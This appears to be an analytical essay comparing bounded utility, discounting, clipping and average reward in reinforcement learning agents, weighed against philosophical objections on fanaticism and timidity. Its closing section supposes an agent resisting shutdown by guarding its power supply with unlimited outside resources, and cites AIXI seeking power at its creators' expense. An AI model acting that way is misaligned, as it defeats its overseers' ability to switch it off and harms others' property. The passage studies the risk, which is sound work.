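The upper limit on utility keeps the value of large gambles low. At λ = 0.1, a fair coin toss that pays a prize on heads and nothing on tails is worth at most ln 2/λ, or about 6.9, however large the prize, and the St. Petersburg game is worth about 4.35.

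These figures don't depend on the agent's wealth, so an agent with a million coins turns down the same bets as an agent with none. The exponential utility therefore bounds a learner's utility without background dependence, but it can't describe an agent that takes risks until it has enough and then becomes careful.

### What discounting does to the exponential

With a discount factor, the return from h steps into the agent's life onwards counts for only γʰ as much. The expected utility becomes

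1 − e^(−λc) × E[e^(−λγʰX)],

where c is the discounted reward so far and X is the later return, discounted back to the current step. Past reward still drops out. But the agent now chooses as if its λ were λγʰ, which shrinks towards 0, so it grows less averse to risk as it ages.

If λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and the two-lever machine is available at every step, the agent plays safe for its first 42 steps. After that, λγʰ is below 0.66 and the agent gambles every time, although the machine and the agent's preferences over whole histories have not changed.

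A policy that gives each state one fixed action can't do this, so the agent needs a clock. Marthe and colleagues credit Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel (1987) with a method that uses a different exponential utility at each step. (The paper prints the factor as γ⁻ʰ, but the derivation gives γʰ.)

### Adding past reward to the state

For other utilities, the fix is to add past reward to the state. The agent at the machine with 0 and the agent at the machine with 9 are then in different states, so each can have its own best action. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) shows that an ordinary decision problem with an extended state can be used to minimize the certainty equivalent of total or discounted cost for any increasing utility function, under conditions that ensure a best policy exists.

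Without discounting, a designer can even use a standard learning algorithm by rewarding the agent at each step with the change in f(G), the utility of its total so far. If f(G) = min(G, 10), an agent that has 9 and wins 5 receives only 1, and an agent that has 10 receives nothing more. These changes add up to the utility of the final total, as in Armstrong's conversion of utilities into rewards.

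Tracking the running total enlarges the state space. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 5 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the total can take 5,001 values, and the agent may need a separate decision for each. The cap makes all totals of 10 or more equivalent, so only 11 levels matter. Marthe and colleagues describe the algorithms that use this method as much more computationally demanding in practice.

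Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the larger state with distributional reinforcement learning. The added number, which they call the stock, starts at a value the designer chooses. After each reward r, the algorithm replaces the stock c with (c + r)/γ, where dividing by γ keeps the stock in the units of the current step. For example, if the stock starts at −10, γ is 0.99 and the agent immediately earns 5, the stock becomes −5/0.99 ≈ −5.05. The agent then needs a return of 5.05 from the next step onwards to reach its target of 10.

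For each combination of state and stock, the algorithm stores the distribution of future returns, and it picks the action with the highest expected f(stock + return). If there is no discounting and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, this works for any utility function of the return. For endless discounted tasks, Pires and colleagues' guarantee requires f to have a limited slope and to satisfy

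f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α between 0 and 1 and every x. This means that multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change any preference. Otherwise, the rescaling of the stock would change the agent's choices.

The condition excludes any curve that approaches its ceiling gradually. Applying it n times gives

f(x/γⁿ) − f(0) = (f(x) − f(0))/αⁿ.

If f increases anywhere above 0, the right-hand side grows without limit as n grows, so f has no upper bound. A utility with an upper bound must therefore be constant above 0. The function min(x, 0) meets this condition. With a starting stock of −10, it gives min(G, 10) − 10, which represents the same preferences as min(G, 10).

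| Utility of total reward G, for G of 0 or more | Does the best choice depend on past reward, without discounting? | Guarantee with a fixed horizon and no discounting? | Guarantee for endless discounted tasks, using only the stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | No | Yes | Yes |
| min(G, 10) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 − e^(−λG) | No | Yes | No |
| 100G/(G + 100) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 if G is above 10, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

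The last utility fails because it jumps, so an agent can put off acting forever, as in Hutter's problem. In Pires and colleagues' example, the target is 0 instead of 10, and an agent can either wait for no reward or stop and collect 1. Stopping at any later step still exceeds the target, so waiting one more step never seems to lower its utility.

The two smooth curves in the table fail only because a discounting agent can't work out from the stock alone how much the remaining rewards count. Bäuerle and Rieder's agent tracks both the discounted reward so far and the current discount weight, and Pires and colleagues suspect that this is why it doesn't need the scaling condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, those after step 1,000 hardly matter, so an agent that planned with both numbers for 1,000 steps would lose very little under either smooth curve.

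### Hitting a target score in Pong

Pires and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Pong, where the reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point conceded. Their agent, DηN, had to bring its discounted return as close as possible to a chosen target, so its utility was minus the distance from that target. This utility falls beyond the target instead of levelling off, but it requires the same memory of past reward. They trained one network on random targets between −9 and 9, then gave it specific targets by setting its starting stock. The table shows averages over 12 training runs.

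| Target | Average return | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent missed by less than 0.3 on average for every target except 4, and the researchers suspect that it saw too few high-scoring games to learn that one. Adding the stock enlarged the state, but the stock doesn't affect how the ball moves, so the researchers could replay each recorded stretch of play with a different stock attached. They couldn't reproduce these results without this step.

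The conditions were favourable. Episodes lasted 25 seconds instead of the usual 30 minutes, because at γ = 0.997 a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32 of an immediate point, and one scored after a minute for 0.07. The researchers also switched off the randomness that Atari tests usually add. The experiment is good evidence that a network can use a running total to decide when to stop scoring, but it provides little evidence about choices between gambles.

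### Separating attitudes to time and risk

A discount factor describes how an agent values delay, and the curve f describes how it values risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets a designer choose the two separately. Its agent tracks the time as well as the stock, so it can use any discount weights that never increase. For a task with a known number of steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds a separate policy for each one. Tracking the time also removes the scaling condition, so smooth utilities such as the exponential are allowed.

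Their example is a grid with six exits, where the agent can't wait and each exit takes a fixed number of moves to reach. The exits pay as follows, with two equally likely amounts at all but one of them:

| Exit | Moves to reach it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 or 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 or 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 or 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 for certain |
| 5 | 10 | 70 or 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 40 or 30 |

Moghimi and colleagues combined three attitudes to risk with two kinds of discounting, and the agent took a different exit under each of the six combinations. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward that arrives after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + t). Because t is counted from the agent's first step, the agent never has reason to abandon its plan.

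| Attitude to risk | Best exit with γ = 0.8 | Best exit with hyperbolic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

A discount factor alone can't produce all of these plans. A risk-neutral agent compares only average payoffs, and for each of exits 3, 4 and 6, some earlier exit has an average at least as high. Such an agent chooses exit 1 if γ is below about 0.76, exit 2 if γ is between about 0.76 and 0.96, and exit 5 if γ is higher, so it never chooses the certain 20.

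Hyperbolic weights make the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer exit and both cautious agents a farther one. Between exits 1 and 2, the hyperbolic weight falls by 50 per cent and the weight with γ = 0.8 falls by 36 per cent, so the risk-neutral agent becomes less willing to wait. Between exits 3 and 5, the hyperbolic weight falls by only 40 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for γ = 0.8. This slower decline makes waiting more attractive to the cautious agents, who have already rejected the early gambles.

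These hyperbolic weights, like power discounting, also make the agent more patient about later rewards than about early ones, a date-dependent preference that a single discount factor can't express.

In a simulated investment problem, the researchers gave an agent an early goal that cost 100 and a late goal that cost 150 and was worth twice as much. Risk-neutral agents with hyperbolic discounting bought the early goal much more often than those with a constant γ. The type of discounting mattered less among strongly risk-averse agents, because they tended to buy a goal as soon as they could afford one.

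Discounting and risk attitude interact even when they are set separately. Moghimi and colleagues prove that if the utility function f is smooth and strictly increasing, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the agent's choices approach those of a risk-neutral agent over time. This happens because late rewards can change the discounted total only slightly, and a smooth function is almost linear over a small range. For exponential utility, they also bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy. With λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that switches after 500 steps loses the equivalent of at most about 0.05 in guaranteed discounted reward, where the maximum return is 100. An agent that combines a smooth ceiling on utility with discounting is therefore cautious mainly early on.

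A hard cap behaves differently, because the utility curve has a corner at the cap and is flat beyond it. If rewards are never negative, an agent that has reached the cap can neither gain nor lose utility, so all actions are equally good. In Pires and colleagues' tests, the agent acted at random whenever it estimated that they were.

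## Do discounting and clipping carry the costs attributed to bounded utility?

Discounting and clipping share some of the problems attributed to bounded utility. A discounting agent is timid about how long its rewards last, and an agent trained on clipped rewards ignores how far a reward exceeds the clipping limit. But a discounting agent doesn't need to know how much reward it has already received, which is one of the stranger requirements bounded utility can impose. Only a utility function that levels off as total reward grows has nearly all the problems philosophers raise.

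### The case against a bound

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 swaps the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

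Anyone who ranks the tickets must refuse some swap, accept every swap, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if some tiny drop in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size. They call it reckless if a sure payoff is always worse than a tiny chance of some larger finite payoff, no matter how good the sure payoff or how tiny the chance. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. An agent that maximises expected utility over some kind of payoff is timid if its utility for those payoffs has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't.

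A bounded agent is also nearly indifferent to scale once the numbers are large. In another of their examples, one coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and a second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the bound, the agent picks the first toss, because one extra second of misery outweighs a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in happy life. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a similar case for utility with a lower bound, where the chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of very many more unhappy lives. Beckstead and Thomas find this negative version especially hard to accept.

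Background dependence is the basis of the "Egyptology" objection, which Derek Parfit first raised in population ethics. If happy lives add less value the more of them there are, the value of helping people today depends on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a version of this problem, and defends the argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

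In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the historians of a utopia are almost sure that the past was just as good. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. With bounded utility, the second policy can be better, because a world with a wonderful past is already so close to the bound that further benefits add almost no utility.

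Readers of the essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which defends bounded utility, asked how to determine the bound. One objected that a bound small enough to affect decisions looks like insensitivity to scale, while an astronomically large one makes no practical difference.

Kosonen's main objection concerns ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose a planner's utility for a total well-being of N is 100N/(N + 100). Alice, the only person affected, can have a well-being of 100 for certain or toss a fair coin for 210 or nothing. If Alice is risk-neutral about her own well-being, the toss is better for her, since it averages 105. The planner assigns the toss an expected utility of 33.9 and the certain 100 a utility of 50, so it chooses the certain 100 and violates ex ante Pareto.

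The problem remains even if Alice is as cautious as the planner. Suppose she has the same utility curve and can either take a certain 100 or toss a coin for 170 or 60. She slightly prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 50.2 against 50. Now suppose other people, whom her choice can't affect, have a total well-being of 1,000 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Compared with the certain 100, her win raises the planner's utility by only 0.5, while her loss lowers it by 12.5, so the planner refuses the toss on her behalf.

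### What a bound offers in return

The main benefit of bounded utility is that it avoids fanaticism. In what Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain endless blissful lives. A donor who maximises expected total value would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson accepts this conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

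Recklessness causes other problems. The St. Petersburg gamble, with prizes in units of utility, is better than every prize it can pay. After any result, the player would swap the prize for a fresh ticket, even though that ticket is no better than the original. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must give up one of two principles. The first is that a prospect is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. The second is that a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. They also show that, with a few weak assumptions, a reckless agent is "infinity-obsessed", meaning that it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for certain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee, who constructed an endless series of bets that an agent with unbounded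 utility finds attractive individually, although taking all of them guarantees a loss.

A bound limits the influence of long shots without removing it. Kosonen considers Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical benefit in exchange for some money. A bounded agent will still pay something, since even a tiny chance of the best outcome is worth a little, but only up to a limit. She notes that a mugger who keeps coming back may get past this limit.

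### Discounting makes an agent timid about duration

The devil's offers can be made to a reinforcement learner if each happy year is treated as a step with a reward of 1. The table gives the expected utility of the first seven tickets for two discounting agents and for a non-discounting agent whose utility levels off as its total reward G grows.

| Rewarded steps | Probability | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | 100G/(G + 100) |
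|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 9.55 | 9.95 | 9.08 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 63.27 | 95.02 | 49.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 99.70 | 630.4 | 90.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 99.60 | 996.0 | 98.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.995 | 99.50 | 995.0 | 99.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 99.40 | 994.0 | 99.39 |

The agent with γ = 0.99 stops at 1,000 steps, the one with γ = 0.999 at 10,000, and the third at 100,000. An agent that maximised the plain sum would accept all 50,000 swaps.

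All three agents that stop are timid. A discounting agent that is sure of 1,000 rewarded steps has a return of (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ). Endless reward with a risk p of getting nothing is worth (1 − p)/(1 − γ). The agent accepts the risk only if p is below γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.004 per cent at γ = 0.99 and about 37 per cent at γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore turns down endless reward if the risk of getting nothing is one in 20,000, while an agent with γ = 0.999 accepts a risk of one in three.

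Beckstead and Thomas give an argument against this kind of timidity, which can be put in terms of rewarded steps. An agent starts with a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 rewarded steps. Each change multiplies the number of steps by ten, except that in one winning case out of a hundred the agent gets one step fewer than before. Each change looks like an obvious improvement, but after a thousand of them the agent gets nothing in that hundredth case. Its chance of a prize has fallen to 9.9 per cent, and the prize has become vast. At γ = 0.99, the agent accepts the first change and refuses the second. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴² to it, far less than it loses by giving up the 999th step in one case out of a hundred.

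The same flattening makes the agent nearly indifferent to scale. Suppose an agent must choose between two options that depend on a coin toss. On heads, the first gives 1,000 rewarded steps and the second gives endless reward. On tails, the first gives a one-time reward of 0.005 and the second gives nothing. The agent chooses the first option, since everything after step 1,000 is worth only 0.0043. The result is worse with penalties, because the agent would accept an endless penalty of 1 per step instead of one lasting 1,000 steps in exchange for an immediate reward of 0.005.

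In return, the agent resists fanaticism. If no reward exceeds 1, all rewards from the next step onwards are together worth at most γ/(1 − γ), or 99 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore won't give up a reward of 1 now for later rewards, however long they would last, unless their probability is at least about 1 per cent. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A mugger whose story has a one-in-a-million chance of being true can get at most 0.0001 of reward from the agent with γ = 0.99. If that agent has a steady reward of 1, it loses only 0.01 per cent of its reward even if the mugger returns at every step and it never grows more suspicious.

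This protection depends on how ordinary rewards compare with the largest possible one. An agent that normally gets 0.00001 per step would give the same mugger its next ten rewards. If the largest possible reward is far above what an agent usually receives, the agent will therefore still give up ordinary rewards for a tiny chance of a huge one, as the reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* said of astronomically large bounds.

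### Why discounting escapes the Egyptology objection

A discounting agent can ignore past reward because it adds the same constant to the value of every option. The agent can also ignore future reward that its actions don't affect, even if it doesn't know how large that reward will be.

Yet Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity leads to background dependence in general. In their example, n lives exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever we do. We can either create n lives with a tiny probability q, only if the distant lives don't exist, or create N lives with probability p, exactly when the distant lives do exist. Even if N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, a timid theory must sometimes say that the second option is no better than the first.

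A discounting agent can make the same choice about rewarded steps. Suppose the agent will get 3,000 rewarded steps with probability p whatever it does. It can add a trillion times as many steps to the end of that run, or it can get a separate chance q of 3,000 steps starting now. At γ = 0.99 it prefers the second option, even if q is only a trillionth of p. However, it does so because the extra steps begin at step 3,001, and they would be worth just as little if the first 3,000 steps gave no reward. Beckstead and Thomas's argument assumes that goods can exist far away without losing value, which is false for a discounting agent when the goods are far away in time.

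Discounting instead has the fault of valuing the same outcome less the later it occurs. If each step is a year and γ is 0.99, saving one life now counts for slightly more than saving a million lives 1,375 years from now. Critics of time preference find this unacceptable because the time at which people live seems to have no bearing on how much their lives matter. Discounting also conflicts with longtermism, which Kosonen describes as the view that the value of our most important acts depends mainly on their possible effects in the far future. A utility function that levels off as the total reward grows avoids this fault because it treats a coin in a thousand years like a coin today.

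The charge of timidity assumes that γ reflects how much the agent values later rewards. If γ instead stands for a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, the agent's utility is the plain sum of rewards, which has no bound. The two readings lead to the same choices as long as the agent can't affect the danger. Suppose someone offers both agents a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ safe, rewarded steps, and immediate death otherwise. The agent facing the hazard compares an expected 1,000 steps with its usual 100 and accepts. The agent with discounted values refuses, because the offer is worth 100 trillionths to it. So an engineer who justifies γ as a hazard rate loses the protection against fanaticism that the discount seemed to give.

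### Clipping ignores size and leaves duration alone

An agent that learns from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, such as DQN, treats all losses of 1 point or more as equal, and all gains of 1 point or more as equal. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and one option loses 1 point on heads and nothing on tails, while the other loses 1,000 points on heads and gains 1 on tails. After clipping, the second option has the higher average (0 against −0.5), although its real average is −499.5. This is a version of Kosonen's lollipop case that could occur in a game.

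Clipping limits the size of each reward but not the number of rewards. Without discounting, an agent with clipped rewards would give up a billion sure rewards of 1 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than 10²¹ of them, which makes it fanatical about duration. A St. Petersburg game with episode lengths as prizes exploits the same lack of a bound. A time limit bounds the total. In an Atari game that ends after 27,000 decisions, an agent can earn at most 27,000 clipped points, so it would not give up a sure point for a chance of less than one in 27,000 at any score.

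Clipping also brings back a small amount of background dependence. If a game awards 10 points at some step whatever the agent does, another 1,600 points at that step add nothing to the clipped reward, but the same 1,600 points one step later would add 1. The dependence is total within a step but doesn't extend to other steps.

Kosonen's conflict with ex ante Pareto also arises with clipping. Suppose an agent's reward is the total benefit to two people, clipped at 1, and it must choose between two options that depend on a fair coin. The first option benefits each person by 1 on heads and neither on tails. The second benefits only one of them, by 0.9, and the coin decides which. Each person expects 0.5 from the first option and 0.45 from the second. The agent expects a clipped reward of 0.5 from the first and 0.9 from the second, so it chooses the second, even though both people have a lower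 expected benefit.

Discounting avoids this conflict if the people discount their own benefits by the same γ and are risk-neutral about the discounted total, since the agent's expected return is then the sum of theirs. If they don't discount, the agent can act against everyone's preferences even when outcomes are certain. At γ = 0.99, it gives everyone a benefit of 1 now rather than 2 after 100 steps, although they would all rather wait.

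### Average reward and the total that levels off

An average-reward agent is indifferent to any finite loss, so it assigns no value to a billion steps at a reward of 1 followed by 0 forever. It would therefore give up those billion rewards for a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, and the agent has it even though its utility stays between 0 and 1. A bound on utility prevents fanaticism about the quantity utility measures, here the long-run average reward, but does not protect anything the average leaves out. The agent also violates ex ante Pareto, because it ranks a temporary benefit as equal to no benefit even if everybody would like it.

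A utility that levels off in total reward best fits the philosophers' description. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount again has utility 100G/(G + 100), but has lost its records. It thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that it has already collected 9,900 coins and a 1 per cent chance that it has collected none. It can choose to receive 50 coins if the total was 9,900, or one coin if the total was 0. The first option adds 0.0049 to its expected utility and the second adds 0.0099. So the agent prefers a 1 per cent chance of one coin to a 99 per cent chance of fifty, and it would pay to find out how many coins it had collected. An agent that maximises discounted reward would take the 99 per cent chance of fifty coins, whatever its discount factor, if it could collect either prize now.

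The exponential utility 1 − e^(−λG) only partly avoids this problem. The total has no effect on the agent's choices if the agent knows it or if it is independent of the gamble. But in the archivist's case, the prizes depend on the unknown total. With λ = 0.1 and a possible past total of 100 instead of 9,900, the exponential agent also chooses the single coin, which adds about 20 times as much expected utility as the fifty.

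An agent near its maximum utility still picks the best option if all the options shrink in value together, because their order stays the same. One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* worried that such an agent would care less and less about everything new, but this overstates the problem. Flattening utility changes the agent's choices when the options differ in risk, or when they add to different background levels of value. The agent loses its reason to choose only if utility has a hard cap and the agent has certainly reached it.

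| Cost or benefit | Discounting with bounded rewards | Clipping without discounting | Average reward | Utility that levels off in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timidity | Yes, about duration | About size, but not about duration | All finite runs of reward are worth nothing | Yes |
| Near-indifference to scale | To length, beyond the effective horizon | To size, above the limit | To any finite number of rewards | To the total, once it is large |
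| Background dependence | No | Within a single step | No | Yes, and only partly for the exponential |
| Arbitrary bound | γ sets where duration stops counting | The clipping limit sets where size stops counting | None beyond the limit on each reward | The curve sets it |
| Conflict with ex ante Pareto | If people weigh time or risk differently | Yes | Yes, over temporary benefits | Yes |
| Freedom from fanaticism | Yes | No, unless episodes have a time limit | No, about endless reward | Yes |
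| Price of its own | Neglects the far future | Treats disasters like small losses | Ignores anything temporary | Has to know the total |

### Are γ and the clipping limit values at all?

An engineer could reply that these objections apply to theories of what is good, while γ and the clipping limit are settings chosen to help a network learn. Atari researchers who train with γ = 0.99 and clipped rewards still judge their agents by unclipped, undiscounted scores, so they don't believe that eating a ghost is worth only as much as eating a pellet.

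The reply shows that the engineer need not hold the view, but it doesn't change how the agent behaves. The Ms. Pac-Man agent trained on clipped rewards pursued ghosts no more than pellets, whatever its designers valued. Clipping and discounting matter less if the designer can check the agent's results against the real goal, such as a game score, and adjust the settings when they distort those results. This is harder if the real goal is decades away, because then nobody can measure how much worse the discount has made the outcome. The reply doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't trained and whose discount weights are part of the definition of what it maximises.

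Another reply is that a trained policy may not maximise its training return. The thresholds above assume exact calculation. At γ = 0.99, 1,000 guaranteed steps are worth 99.9957, and eternity with a one-in-20,000 risk of getting nothing is worth 99.9950. A network would have to distinguish these values to turn down eternity, but ordinary estimation errors are much larger than the difference. We should therefore not expect a real agent to show these exact preferences.

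Timidity and protection against fanaticism both follow from maximising the bounded return, so an agent that doesn't maximise it might be neither as timid nor as safe from long shots as its objective implies. In practice, limited experience probably protects a learner more than the bound does. An agent makes about 50 million decisions during 200 million frames of Atari. An event with a one-in-a-trillion chance at each decision has about a 0.005 per cent chance of occurring at all in that time. If it never occurs, an algorithm that learns only from the rewards it receives can't take it into account, unless the network generalises from something similar.

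Philosophers have also proposed ignoring very small probabilities deliberately. Kosonen traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli and reports that the Comte de Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. She shows that one problem with this policy is that a trader could exploit someone who follows it by mixing gambles until the important outcomes fall below the threshold. A learner's neglect has no fixed threshold, and it stops as soon as the agent learns a model that lets it consider events it has never seen. Bounds therefore matter most for agents that plan with such models, especially AIXI.

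### A bounded agent can still want certainty

Bounding an agent's utility does not necessarily limit its ambition. A participant in the online discussion *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* found large but bounded utilities reassuring, because a sensible agent would then do ordinary things such as keeping its options open and raising the probability of the great outcome. But a powerful agent may raise that probability in ways that are far from ordinary.

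Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 gets a reward of 1 at every step and sees a one-in-a-million chance that someone will switch it off before the next one. Removing that danger is worth about 0.0001 of reward, so the agent won't give up more reward than that to do it. But if guarding its power supply uses only money, electricity or other people's property, and none of these appears in its reward, then nothing in its utility limits how much of them it will use. Once it has removed this danger, it has the same reason to remove a one-in-a-billion danger. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that AIXI would arguably seek power to maximise its return, whatever rewards its creators chose to give it and even at their expense. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to deduct reward for the effort it spends on precautions. At γ = 0.99, a deduction of 1 now deters any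 precaution that raises the chance of keeping all later reward by less than about 1 percentage point.
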